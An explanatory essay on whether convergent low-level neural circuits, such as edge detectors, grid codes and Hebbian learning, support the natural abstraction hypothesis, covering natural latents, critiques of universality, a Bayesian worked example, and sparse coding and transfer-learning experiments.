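# Does convergence in low-level neural circuits tell us anything about high-level concepts?

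## Neural circuits, concepts and the natural abstraction hypothesis

Brains and artificial neural networks both process information using many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. In a brain, the units are neurons, and evolution, growth and experience shape the connections. In an artificial network, the units are numbers in a computer program, and a training procedure adjusts the connections until the network does a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph. Engineers rarely copy a brain's detailed wiring, but researchers sometimes find parts in trained networks like those neuroscientists had already found in animals, such as detectors for edges in an image and units that mark out space in a regular grid.

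Such a match is an example of circuit-level convergence, in which systems that formed separately arrive at the same low-level wiring, tuning (what a unit responds to) or dynamics (how a network's activity changes over time). This convergence can occur between two species whose ancestors diverged long ago, between two artificial networks, or between an animal and a machine.

Concepts such as "tree", "agent" and "fairness" are higher-level than neural circuits. They are compact summaries of the world that a mind reasons with. Someone who knows that the tall thing by the fence is a tree can predict that it will still be there tomorrow and give shade in summer, without knowing anything about its cells. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed since about 2020, the world can be summarized compactly, human concepts are among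 these summaries, and many kinds of mind will learn the same ones.

Several writers on the natural abstraction hypothesis have cited matching circuits as evidence for it. How strongly this supports the hypothesis depends on what the circuits do and what exactly the hypothesis claims, since an edge detector is much lower-level than the concept of a tree, and fairness is more abstract still.

### From simple responses to complex ones

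The receptive field of a neuron is the part or pattern of the input to which it responds. For example, a neuron in a monkey's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, might fire rapidly when a vertical bar of light appears a little to the left of where the monkey is looking. It would fire more weakly if the bar tilted, and hardly at all if the bar were horizontal or appeared somewhere else. Neuroscientists call such a neuron orientation-selective. The receptive field of a unit in an artificial network is likewise the patch of pixels that can affect it and the pattern within that patch that activates it most strongly.

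In smell, by contrast, each sensory neuron in a mouse's nose usually carries one of roughly a thousand receptor types. Neurons with the same receptor type are scattered across the lining of the nose, but their fibres run to the same few glomeruli, which are clusters of connections in the olfactory bulb at the front of the brain. Each glomerulus pools the signals from neurons with the same receptor type. When the mouse sniffs a banana, the odour molecules bind to several receptor types and activate the corresponding glomeruli together, while mint activates a different pattern of glomeruli.

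An attractor is a set of activity patterns that a network settles into and can use to hold a value. Fruit flies use one to keep track of their heading. The neurons act as if they were arranged in a ring. Near neighbours excite each other and inhibition suppresses the rest, which leaves a single bump of activity somewhere on the ring. If noise distorts the bump, the connections restore its shape. The bump stays roughly in place while the fly stands still, even in the dark, and moves around the ring as the fly turns, so its position indicates the fly's heading.

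In sensory processing, early neurons tend to respond to simple features and later ones to complex features. Cells in the retina respond to small spots of light or dark. A cortical neuron that adds up signals from several spot detectors in a row responds best to a bar along that row, which makes it orientation-selective. Neurons that combine signals from bar detectors can respond to corners and curves. Several stages later, in the temporal lobe, some neurons respond to faces or whole objects across much of the visual field. *Hebbian Natural Abstractions: Mathematical Foundations* (Jan Kirchner and Sam, 2022) calls this picture the hierarchical processing framework, in which neurons higher in the cortical hierarchy process higher-order information. The paper notes that the framework leaves out feedback connections and the mixing of the senses.

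### The three parts of the hypothesis

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divided the hypothesis into three claims.

The first is abstractability. For most physical systems, the information that matters "far away" from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system. A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but one needs only its angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox. Wentworth's main explanation is chaos. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their positions grow until nobody can predict where any ball is, while the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed. Only those few numbers remain predictable, so they make up the summary.

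Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. One of the hypothesis's claims can be true while another is false. The world might abstract well even though people use idiosyncratic categories, or people might use good summaries that a differently built mind would never find. Evidence from circuits bears mainly on convergence, because finding the same type of neuron in a fly and a monkey doesn't show which summaries people use when they talk about trees.

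Wentworth regarded the first two claims as empirical and convergence as more mathematical, to be studied with theorems as well as experiments. The tools to test the hypothesis did not exist in 2021. He planned to simulate realistic systems in detail, compute which information survives at a distance, check whether people recognise it, and then train various learners on the same systems to see what they learn. The practical motive was AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want. People care about trees and other people, and hardly ever about arrangements of atoms, so it would help a good deal if an AI system formed the same concepts as people. Whether human values are natural abstractions is a separate question.

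Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) make a different distinction in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work. They separate a universality hypothesis, that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, from a redundant information hypothesis, that natural abstractions are well described mathematically as functions of redundant or conserved information. Information is redundant if it can be recovered from many different parts of a system. A gear's rotational speed is redundant because one can work it out from any small patch, given the average velocity of the atoms there and their distance from the axis. The velocity of a single atom is not redundant, because a distant patch contains no information about it. Someone could accept universality but reject this account of it, or find the mathematics sound but doubt that actual minds follow it.

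Chan, Lang and Jenner divide universality into four claims. The first is that most cognitive systems draw on the same relatively small body of information. That alone would allow endless variety in their abstractions, since one mind could track a gear's speed and temperature separately while another tracked only some weighted sum of the two. The second claim is therefore that the abstractions minds use are roughly discrete, so they include speed and temperature but not arbitrary mixtures. The third is that general-purpose minds can learn any of these abstractions once they encounter it, as a person who has never seen snow learns the concept from a few examples. The fourth is that humans and machine-learning models both belong to the class of minds these claims cover. When they wrote, no theorem established any form of universality, and none of the mathematics showed that natural abstractions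 are discrete.

The more recent *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that learners converge on shared abstractions, but argues that this doesn't show the abstractions are mostly features of the world. It compares them to the body shape shared by sharks and dolphins, which evolved because both needed to swim fast and efficiently. Squid also swim, but they have no spine and their shape is quite different. On this view, learners agree when their data, their goals and the pressures on them are alike, and may stop agreeing when the architecture or the training changes. One reader replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to save time and memory, are close to universal. If so, this hypothesis differs less from the natural abstraction hypothesis than it seems to, at least for concepts that those pressures alone would produce.

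### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the most developed mathematical version of the idea. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations, though it isn't directly observed. A latent variable Λ (lambda) is a natural latent over two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: the parts are independent given the latent, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once Λ is known, learning about one part is no help in predicting the other.
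- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to recover the latent, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Either condition is easy to meet without the other. The colour of a bicycle's frame in a photograph is redundant, because almost any small patch of the frame reveals it, but two patches may also share lighting and blur, which the colour does not account for. A full record of X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, but it cannot all be reconstructed from X₂. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed motions in well-separated chunks are approximately independent.

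A coin of unknown bias illustrates the conditions. Suppose it is flipped 1,000 times and the flips are divided into two batches of 500. Before seeing any flips, an observer who knows nothing about the coin considers every number of heads from 0 to 500 equally likely in the second batch. If the first batch contains 310 heads, the observer should expect about 310 in the second, give or take 15, so the batches are strongly dependent. If the observer then learns from a reliable source that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, they should expect 300, give or take 11. The first batch no longer affects the forecast, which means that the bias mediates between the batches.

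The coin's bias is also nearly redundant, meaning that it can be estimated closely from either batch alone. The proportion of heads in n flips of a coin with bias p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). This is largest at p = ½, where 500 flips give √(0.25/500), or about 0.022. Each batch therefore gives the bias to within about 0.02, and the two estimates will usually be close together. They don't depend on the exact order of heads and tails, which makes up nearly all the information in a batch. The bias would not be nearly redundant if each flip were treated as a separate part, because one flip gives very little information about it. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point with 1,000 rolls of a die, where grouping the rolls into two halves should give much tighter error bounds than treating each roll as a separate part.

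No batch reveals the bias exactly, so the redundancy condition holds only approximately. The shortfall is measured as entropy, the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one part. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy. Wentworth and Lorell work out a case with two batches of 1,000 flips, asking only whether heads or tails form the majority in the first. After seeing the second batch, an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty remains, mostly from coins with a bias very near one half.

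Their main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. It assumes that they assign the same probabilities to the observations, that they agree on how to divide those observations into X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation, which means that it explains all of the dependence between the two parts. Bob's model is otherwise unrestricted. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

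If Alice's latent is natural, X₁ and X₂ each determine its value, so its value is information they share. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so his latent must contain everything they share and therefore determines Alice's. In the coin example, Bob's latent might include both the bias and the year on the coin, and it would still determine the bias. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of his only if it is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. The result still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately. In the example with the majorities, the bias is proven to determine the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

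This theorem about translation between minds is narrower than the natural abstraction hypothesis. Many systems have no natural latent. Where one exists, the theorem guarantees that Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's, provided that his model explains the two parts as fully as hers does. It doesn't guarantee that a brain or a network would learn such a latent as a separate variable. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that a system whose predictions must pass through a narrow channel should often end up with a natural latent, because it is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts.

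Two criticisms that Chan, Lang and Jenner made of the earlier theory also apply here. First, information theory doesn't account for how information is encoded. A good cipher preserves all the information in a message but makes it useless to anyone without the key, so two minds could "share" a latent that neither could extract from the other in practice. Second, the results depend on how we divide a system into parts. Suppose two particles always lie on the same side of a line, both left or both right. The system contains redundant information if we describe it by the particles' two positions, since either position reveals the side, but none if we describe it by their midpoint and the distance between them, which is equally valid in physics. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that Alice and Bob agree on the parts, but creatures with very different senses may not.

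A gap in the theory of natural latents has closed since the paper appeared. A looser definition of a natural latent allows one part to leave the latent uncertain, as long as the other part would add almost no information about it. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, published in 2025, Wentworth and Lorell argued that wherever an approximate latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind exists too. One step of the argument turned out to be invalid, and a new proof followed in August 2026. The result makes the stricter definition more usable, because the looser kind is easier to look for in data.

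### Where circuits enter the argument

Nothing in this mathematics mentions neurons. The link to circuits comes from other texts, which differ in how much weight they put on it.

Chris Olah, a leading researcher in interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks), commented on a post about the natural abstraction hypothesis that interpretability researchers discuss closely related ideas under the names "universality" and "convergent learning". Olah added that different networks develop the same circuits as well as the same features, and gave the example of a circuit that detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture. This evidence comes only from artificial networks, and Olah claimed only that the ideas are closely related. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah also said that some low-level features in vision networks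 seem to mirror findings in neuroscience. Olah counted CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, as further evidence for universality because its early stages resembled those of other vision models, although other parts of the model differed markedly.

Sam and Kirchner attempted something more ambitious. Their stated aim in *Hebbian Natural Abstractions: Introduction* (2022) was to derive the hypothesis from computational neuroscience, and so explain why people with different upbringings end up with the same concept of a tree. They start from Hebb's principle, that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. Left to itself this rule makes connections grow without limit, so they add a decay term:

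τ · Δwᵢ = xᵢ · y − ρ · wᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activity of input i, wᵢ is the strength of its connection, and y is the neuron's output, which is the sum of the inputs weighted by their connection strengths. τ sets the pace of learning and ρ the rate of decay. When the connection strengths w have stopped changing on average, they satisfy Cw = ρw, where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs. This means w is an eigenvector of C. Under some further assumptions, it is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, called the first principal component.

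Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each with variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The eigenvectors of C are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.8, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2. The neuron ends up adding its inputs, so it responds to what they have in common and ignores their difference. Among neurons that connect to one another, the same rule makes the strength of each connection proportional to the correlation between the two cells, and the circuit amplifies signals that arrive along several routes at once.

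That resembles the redundancy condition, and it gives a concrete reason why a brain might favour information that appears in many places. But the derivation ends with a weighted sum of inputs, and the concept of a tree is not a weighted sum of light intensities. Neither post shows that layers of such neurons would form this concept, or that different brains would form the same version of it. Sam and Kirchner describe the mathematics in *Mathematical Foundations* as standard introductory material and a first-order approximation.

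The clearest appeal to biology is Kirchner's short note *Neuroscience and Natural Abstractions*. Kirchner observes that orientation-selective neurons occur in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques, and takes the spread of such response types to suggest that biological information processing may be highly stereotyped. Kirchner adds that artificial networks with near-human performance develop representations surprisingly similar to those in brains. Chan, Lang and Jenner quote the note in full in their survey of related work, as an overview of what neuroscience can reveal about the naturalness of abstractions across species. They also report mixed evidence from machine learning. Image networks often develop similar circuits, but researchers have also found features unique to individual networks. In one set of experiments, networks trained on a simple algebraic task learned different representations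 even when they had the same architecture and saw the training data in the same order.

Half of Kirchner's note is a caveat that universality in biology cannot mean perfect replication of a feature in every animal. Some animals have orientation pinwheels, in which neurons with different preferred orientations are arranged around a point, and others lack them. Reptiles have a distinctive three-layered cortex. According to Kirchner, how and where a general principle shows up in a brain depends on anatomy, genetic lineage and ecology, and universality suggests only that species share "broad principles or abstractions" underlying the function of cognitive systems. Here "abstractions" means principles a scientist might use to describe many brains, whereas the natural abstraction hypothesis is about the summaries that minds themselves reason with. The note offers no evidence about which of these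 summaries a fly or a turtle shares with a macaque.

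## Four arguments that lead from circuits to concepts

A rat in a maze can work out where it is by looking at landmarks, recognising the smell of a corner, or adding up its own steps and turns, which is called path integration. These methods all estimate the same thing, the rat's position, which is a fact about the rat and the maze whether or not the rat's brain keeps track of it.

The variable is what the brain represents, in this case position. The code is the pattern of activity that represents it, and the mechanism is the process that computes it, such as path integration. Rats have grid cells, neurons that each fire at the points of a regular triangular (or "hexagonal") lattice as the animal moves around. That lattice is part of the code, not of the maze, and a brain could represent the same position in many other ways.

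A brain could encode position in a corridor of 60 places, numbered 0 to 59, with 60 neurons that each fire at a single place. It could also use 12 neurons, in groups of three, four and five, with each group registering the remainder when the place number is divided by the size of the group. Place 47 gives remainders of 2, 3 and 2, and no other place gives the same three, so the 12 neurons can distinguish all 60 places. Each of them fires at regular intervals along the corridor, much as a grid cell does across a floor. The two codes carry the same information, and either could be based on landmarks or on path integration.

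The natural abstraction hypothesis is about variables. In Wentworth and Lorell's theory, any two natural latents over the same parts of a system determine each other, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The theory therefore identifies a variable but not how it is encoded. A commenter on the critical essay *Abstractions are not Natural* similarly argued that the natural abstraction is distance, not the metre, since other cultures have measured distance in yards, cubits and stadia.

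The hypothesis is thus consistent with two animals having quite different codes for position. Animals that share a code or mechanism might also use it for different variables. For example, a ring of neurons like the one that tracks a fly's heading could equally track the time of day, which is also circular. A matching circuit therefore supports the hypothesis only indirectly, through an argument that connects the circuit to what the two systems represent, and then to concepts such as "tree" or "agent". There are at least four such arguments: induction, shared pressure, construction and reuse.

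### Induction and shared pressure

The simplest argument is inductive. Separately formed systems have converged at the lower levels, so they will probably converge at the higher ones. Kirchner's note on orientation-selective neurons comes close to this argument.

Induction from circuits to concepts needs a representative sample, and early stages of processing may not provide one. Their simple responses make them easy to study and to recognise in another system, but may also leave systems the least room to differ. Systems that share these simple parts could still build different concepts from them. The inductive argument would be damaged most if agreement fell steadily from edges to textures to objects, because the same reasoning would then predict little agreement about agents or fairness.

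Shared pressure is one reason the levels might behave alike. Brains and artificial networks have to make predictions with limited resources. If this demand produced the matching circuits and also acts on concepts, it may produce matching concepts. Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that a system whose reasoning must survive the loss of individual inputs will tend to track natural latents, because a natural latent contains everything that each input reveals on its own. For example, a rat that can find its position from either landmarks or smells can still find it in the dark.

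*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two related ideas from research on artificial networks. According to the simplicity bias hypothesis, the usual training method tends to settle on structurally simple representations, which usually work well on new data. According to the multitask hypothesis, fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A robot whose only task is to pick ripe tomatoes could rely on redness. If it must also predict which tomatoes will bruise in a lorry and which will keep until Friday, it probably needs to represent something closer to ripeness. According to the paper, the evidence mostly suggests that some convergence can sometimes be found between models trained for similar tasks, and it is unclear how widely the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks are converging on one shared statistical model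 of reality, holds.

*Abstractions are not Natural* describes a thought experiment that shows both the appeal of shared pressure and its main weakness. An agent sees a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels and moves a cursor that can flip them. It scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A program with a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels would work perfectly well. If training penalised long programs, the agent would be more likely to learn one rule for the top half and one for the bottom, which would be an abstraction.

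A second agent has the same grid and the same penalty, but is rewarded for white pixels around the outer rim and black pixels in the central 4 by 4 square. The essay predicts that this agent would divide the grid into rim and middle. The first agent's division into top and bottom halves gives no clue to whether a pixel is central, because each half contains 8 of the 16 central pixels. Pressure for brevity made both agents form abstractions, but their goals determined which ones.

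Goals may matter more at higher levels, where a mind has to leave out more. A commenter on Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* compared this to data compression. The best way to compress a file depends on the user's goals only when the compression discards information. A botanist would want a compressed photograph to keep the edges of the leaves, while a decorator might care only about the colours.

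The shared pressure argument would be seriously weakened if systems with the same data, similar limits and equally broad abilities predicted equally well using different high-level concepts. It would also lose its basis if the low-level matches had another cause, such as common ancestry or the engineers' design choices.

### Construction and reuse

The construction argument is that brains and networks build concepts out of low-level features, so convergence in the features carries over to the concepts. Sam and Kirchner try to get from Hebb's principle to a shared concept of a tree in roughly this way. The argument needs the extra premise that the building process adds little freedom of its own, which is hard to defend because the same parts can be combined in many ways. English, Finnish and Vietnamese, for example, share most of their letters but few of their words. Ten yes-or-no features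 can occur in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a category can include or exclude each combination, so the ten features allow 2¹⁰²⁴ categories, a number with 309 digits.

Shared features do limit how much two systems' concepts can differ, because later stages can't recover information that an earlier stage has thrown away. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two hypothetical systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. The second might well never form the concept of blue. Two systems with the same early features can't differ in this way, but they can still differ in how they use those features.

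One could test the construction argument by copying the early layers of one network into several others and training the remaining layers on different tasks. If the networks then formed different concepts, shared features would not be enough to produce shared concepts. Finding the same concepts built on different features would also count against the argument. Some people who are deaf and blind follow speech by the Tadoma method, resting a hand on the speaker's face to feel the movements. One critic of the essay cited this to argue that people without sight or hearing can use the same abstractions as everyone else. If so, this supports the natural abstraction hypothesis but counts against the construction argument, since the concepts match although the sensory input doesn't. This case isn't a clean test of either, because deaf-blind people have human brains and learn from people who already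 have the concepts.

According to the reuse argument, the circuits that handle space also handle concepts, so if the spatial circuits are alike in many animals, the concepts they organise may be alike too. But a circuit can determine the layout of a set of concepts without determining their content. For example, one wine merchant's brain might use the cells that map a room to map wines by sweetness and price, while another's might use the same code and mechanism to map them by acidity and age.

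If damage to the spatial circuits left people's understanding of concepts intact, that would count against the claim that concepts depend on these circuits. If people with the same grid-like code arranged the same items along different dimensions, we could infer little from the code about which concepts they shared. The hypothesis would have much better support if people from different backgrounds arranged the items along the same dimensions without any training.

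### How much a match can tell us: an invented example

Each of the four arguments gives a reason to think that matching circuits are more likely if concepts converge than if they don't. By Bayes' theorem, the more likely they are in the first case relative to the second, the more finding them should raise our confidence that concepts converge. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose someone starts out 50 per cent confident that many kinds of mind form the same high-level concepts. If this is true, they expect to find edge detectors in both monkeys and artificial networks with probability 0.95. If it is false, they still expect to find them with probability 0.90, because images are full of edges and almost any visual system could use them. After finding the edge detectors, their confidence should be

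(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The discovery moves their confidence from 50 per cent to about 51 per cent. Suppose they instead find that two systems with different senses and different training sort unfamiliar objects into the same categories. They give this a probability of 0.6 if concepts converge and 0.2 if they don't, so their confidence rises from 50 per cent to 75 per cent (0.30/0.40). If concepts converge, this result is less probable than edge detectors, but it is three times as likely as it would be if they don't, whereas the ratio for edge detectors is only about 1.06.

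It would take about 20 independent findings with a ratio of 1.06 to equal one with a ratio of 3. Finding edge detectors in 20 more networks wouldn't be enough, because those findings wouldn't be independent. If the abundance of edges in images explains the detectors in one network, it explains them in the others too.

Failing to find edge detectors would have been more informative. The probability of that result is 0.05 if concepts converge and 0.10 if they don't, so confidence in convergence would have dropped to 33 per cent.

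Someone convinced by the shared pressure argument could object that 0.90 is too high. If concepts fail to converge, they might say, it is probably because efficient prediction has many equally good solutions, so we should be less sure of finding the same edge detectors everywhere. With 0.50 instead, the discovery would raise confidence to about 66 per cent. Much of the disagreement over low-level circuits is about how likely the match would have been even if concepts didn't converge.

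### One set of abstractions or a menu

The calculation treats "concepts converge" as a single claim, but the phrase can mean at least two things. In a comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Maxwell distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that compact summaries are good enough for a wide range of predictions, from a stronger "unique abstraction hypothesis". The stronger version also requires that each phenomenon have only one natural summary, so that people and AI systems would end up with the same one.

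Maxwell accepted only the useful version, in which the world limits the range of useful abstractions but different minds may use different ones. Languages, cultures and academic fields develop different abstractions even though human brains are nearly identical, and the existence of competing scientific schools seems to count against a unique natural theory of anything. Maxwell was still optimistic about AI alignment, because an AI system might learn a wide range of useful abstractions that included the human ones. If the range were manageable, people could search it for the ones they wanted.

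In reply to another comment, Wentworth takes a position somewhere in between: different minds may use different natural abstractions, but they draw them from a roughly discrete set. As evidence, Wentworth points out that people can work out what a word means without an enormous number of examples, which would be impossible if there were too many candidate meanings. This is a good argument that people share a short list of candidates, but it is weaker evidence that the list comes from the world, since it could come from human brains instead.

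A third commenter offered a harder case from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins. Traditional Pacific navigators sailing between two islands imagine a third island off to the side and track its position relative to the stars during the voyage. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was a refuge for emergencies, but it was sometimes entirely imaginary. The navigators found bird's-eye maps extremely difficult to understand. The commenter took this to show that concepts depend heavily on people's tasks and tools.

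But navigators of both kinds reach their destinations, so both must keep track of how much of the voyage remains. Much of the difference between them may therefore be in the code and the mechanism. If so, they could still share a variable, but a shared variable may do little to help two people understand each other.

Circuit evidence supports the claim that there is a limited set of workable options better than the claim that there is a single best one. A match shows, at best, that two systems use the same option. Support for uniqueness would also require evidence that no other option would have worked as well.

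### Who chooses the summary?

*Abstractions are not Natural* goes further than Maxwell, arguing that when two systems share abstractions, this is almost entirely because they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. Changing the camera removes the concept of blue, and changing the scoring rule removes the concepts of the top and bottom halves of the grid. If the hypothesis applies only to systems that match in all these respects, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

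One defender replied that only the environment has to be mostly the same. Different senses don't prevent convergence if the systems are capable enough. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. Goals and constraints can also differ, as long as they reward fairly general abilities. The defender accepted that finding no convergence under different goals and constraints would be one of the standard ways to falsify the hypothesis. A system could avoid natural abstractions, for instance by simulating everything at the quantum level, but it would need an enormous amount of computation or data.

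Another commenter thought the theory's real foundation was what it could prove about "the distribution of environments", not the bare statement that minds will converge. This helps explain why the pixel game is less damaging than it looks. Every round starts from a random configuration. If the pixels are independent, no pixel carries information about any other, so there is nothing redundant for a natural latent to capture and the useful categories come entirely from the scoring rule. By contrast, in a forest, one branch reveals a good deal about the rest of the tree, whether the observer wants fruit, timber or shade. The defence works to the extent that the environments minds actually face are more like forests than random grids, which is an empirical question.

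Physicists have a similar dispute over macrostates, which are coarse descriptions of a system, such as the pressure and volume of a gas. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore argue that macrostates are both subjective and objective. If they were purely subjective, an ice cube would melt because somebody had become ignorant enough of it. Physicists also have well-tested theories of the same fluid at several levels of description, whereas only one level could be correct if macrostates were purely objective.

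On Shalizi and Moore's account, an observer starts with whatever they can measure and want to know about. If past measurements would improve a forecast based on the present ones, the present description is incomplete, and the observer adds variables until the past no longer helps. Shalizi and Moore show that any starting set of measurements has a unique coarsest description that meets this standard.

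Someone who measures only the angle of a swinging pendulum can't tell from one reading which way it is moving, but an earlier reading would help. Once they also measure its velocity, they no longer need the earlier reading. Someone who measures only the pendulum's colour has no reason to add angle or velocity, because the colour stays the same. The starting measurements depend on the observer, but the variables they then have to add depend on the pendulum.

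Matching sensory circuits therefore play a modest role in the argument. Two animals with similar early vision start from similar measurements, so if both predicted what they see as well as possible, they should arrive at equivalent descriptions of it. Real animals and networks predict much less well than that, and each can stop refining its description once it is good enough for its own purposes.

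## Edge detectors in vision

Edge detectors are the most familiar example of circuit-level convergence. Jan Kirchner noted that orientation-selective neurons occur in animals from flies to macaques. Engineers find similar filters in almost every network they train on photographs. Researchers can explain in some detail why these detectors form, so we can check whether the same causes would produce high-level concepts.

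The neurons to explain are the simple cells of the primary visual cortex. Their receptive fields are localised (each covers a small part of the scene), oriented, and bandpass (each cell responds to detail of a certain coarseness but not to anything much finer or coarser).

### Sparse coding

In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, derived all three properties from two requirements: a code for natural images should preserve the information in them, and it should use few active units at a time. They treated a patch of an image as a sum of small templates φᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient aᵢ that represents the activity of one unit. Their procedure looks for the templates and activities that minimise

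E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

I(x, y) is the brightness of the patch at each point. The squared term is the reconstruction error, which grows as the sum of templates gets further from the patch. The S term penalizes activity. S(x) can be log(1 + x²) or |x|, σ is a scaling constant, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the error.

The penalty depends on how the activity is distributed as well as on how much there is. Take S(x) = log(1 + x²) with σ = 1, and compare three codes whose squared activities add up to 4. The penalty is lowest, at log 5 or about 1.61, when a single unit has an activity of 2. It rises to 2.20 for two units at √2 and 2.77 for four units at 1.

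A separate template for every pixel would reconstruct any patch perfectly, but a single edge across a patch of 16 by 16 pixels could then activate most of the 256 units. Templates with stripes across the whole patch do little better, because forming one sharp edge takes many carefully aligned stripe patterns of different widths. A template that looks like a short piece of edge can represent the edge almost by itself. Natural scenes are full of edges, so over many patches, these templates represent them with the fewest active units.

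Olshausen and Field started with 192 random templates and trained them on patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, the vast majority of the templates were localised, oriented and selective for scale. The match with simple cells was good but not exact. For example, the templates were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while the ratio for the receptive fields of simple cells is about 2.

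The edges came from the photographs, not from a bias built into the procedure. The procedure learned single pixels when Olshausen and Field gave it images made of scattered, independent pixels, and gratings when they gave it images made of a few overlapping gratings.

They also found that a simpler method, principal component analysis, fails on natural images. Its components spread across the whole image patch, and most don't resemble any known cortical receptive field. Principal components reflect only the correlations between pairs of pixels. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), Olshausen and Field measured the statistics of all pairs of nearby pixels in a picture of squiggly lines, then generated a new picture with the same pairwise statistics. The lines disappeared unless the new picture matched the statistics of 3-by-3 blocks of pixels, because it takes at least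 three points to define a line. The Hebbian rule that Sam and Kirchner used to approach the concept of a tree learns the first principal component, so on natural images it would not even produce a full set of edge detectors.

Nonlinear versions of the rule do better. In *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, Brito and Gerstner (2016) showed that sparse coding and several other models amount to Hebbian learning with a nonlinear response. On natural images, receptive field shape depended strongly on the image statistics and only modestly on the choice of nonlinearity. Localised receptive fields did not require sparse activity.

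Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, reached a similar conclusion with a single artificial neuron. They trained it, without penalising activity, to distinguish two kinds of artificial signal, one with longer-range correlations than the other. Its receptive field became localised when the signals resembled runs of black and white pixels, but not when their values followed a bell curve. The result doesn't explain orientation, but it suggests that limiting activity is one of several ways to produce such filters, all of which depend on the statistics of the input.

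### From general to specific features

Engineers found much the same filters in networks trained to classify photographs without a sparseness penalty. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski et al., 2014) reported that the first layers of image networks contained Gabor filters (stripes that fade out away from the centre) and blobs of colour so reliably that people suspected a software bug when they found anything else. The filters appeared with different datasets and training objectives.

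The last layer of a classifier can't be so general, because each of its units stands for one category in the training labels. Yosinski and colleagues measured where layers change from general to specific. They randomly split the 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet into groups A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 photographs, and trained an eight-layer network on each group. Then they copied the first few layers of network A into a new network, froze them so that training could not change them, and trained the remaining layers on group B. As a control, they did the same with layers copied from network B.

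A network trained on B from scratch classified 62.5 per cent of test images correctly. Copying one or two layers from A reduced accuracy by almost nothing, copying three reduced it a little, and copying four to seven reduced it more. In the control, freezing the middle layers reduced accuracy even though they came from network B, because neighbouring layers had adapted to one another in ways that retraining could not restore. This explained most of the loss at layers three to five. At layers six and seven, the control's accuracy had nearly recovered, so most of the remaining loss came from features that were too specific to the classes in A.

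A random split puts some dog and cat breeds in each group, so Yosinski and colleagues also tried splitting the classes into 551 man-made and 449 natural ones. When they copied seven layers, accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random split. Features from the dissimilar task were still better than random weights, which reduced accuracy to near chance once they filled three layers.

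These results count against the construction argument, which holds that shared features lead to shared concepts. Networks with identical early layers learned to sort artefacts or living things, depending on their labels. But people supplied those labels, so the experiment doesn't show which categories the networks would have formed without them.

Later networks show a less clear division between general and specific layers. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024) repeated the man-made and natural split with ResNet50, a much deeper network. It kept 92.5 per cent of its original accuracy even when they copied and froze all 49 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Smaller networks of the same family kept considerably less. If depth inevitably caused specialisation, the deeper and more accurate networks should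 have specialised more.

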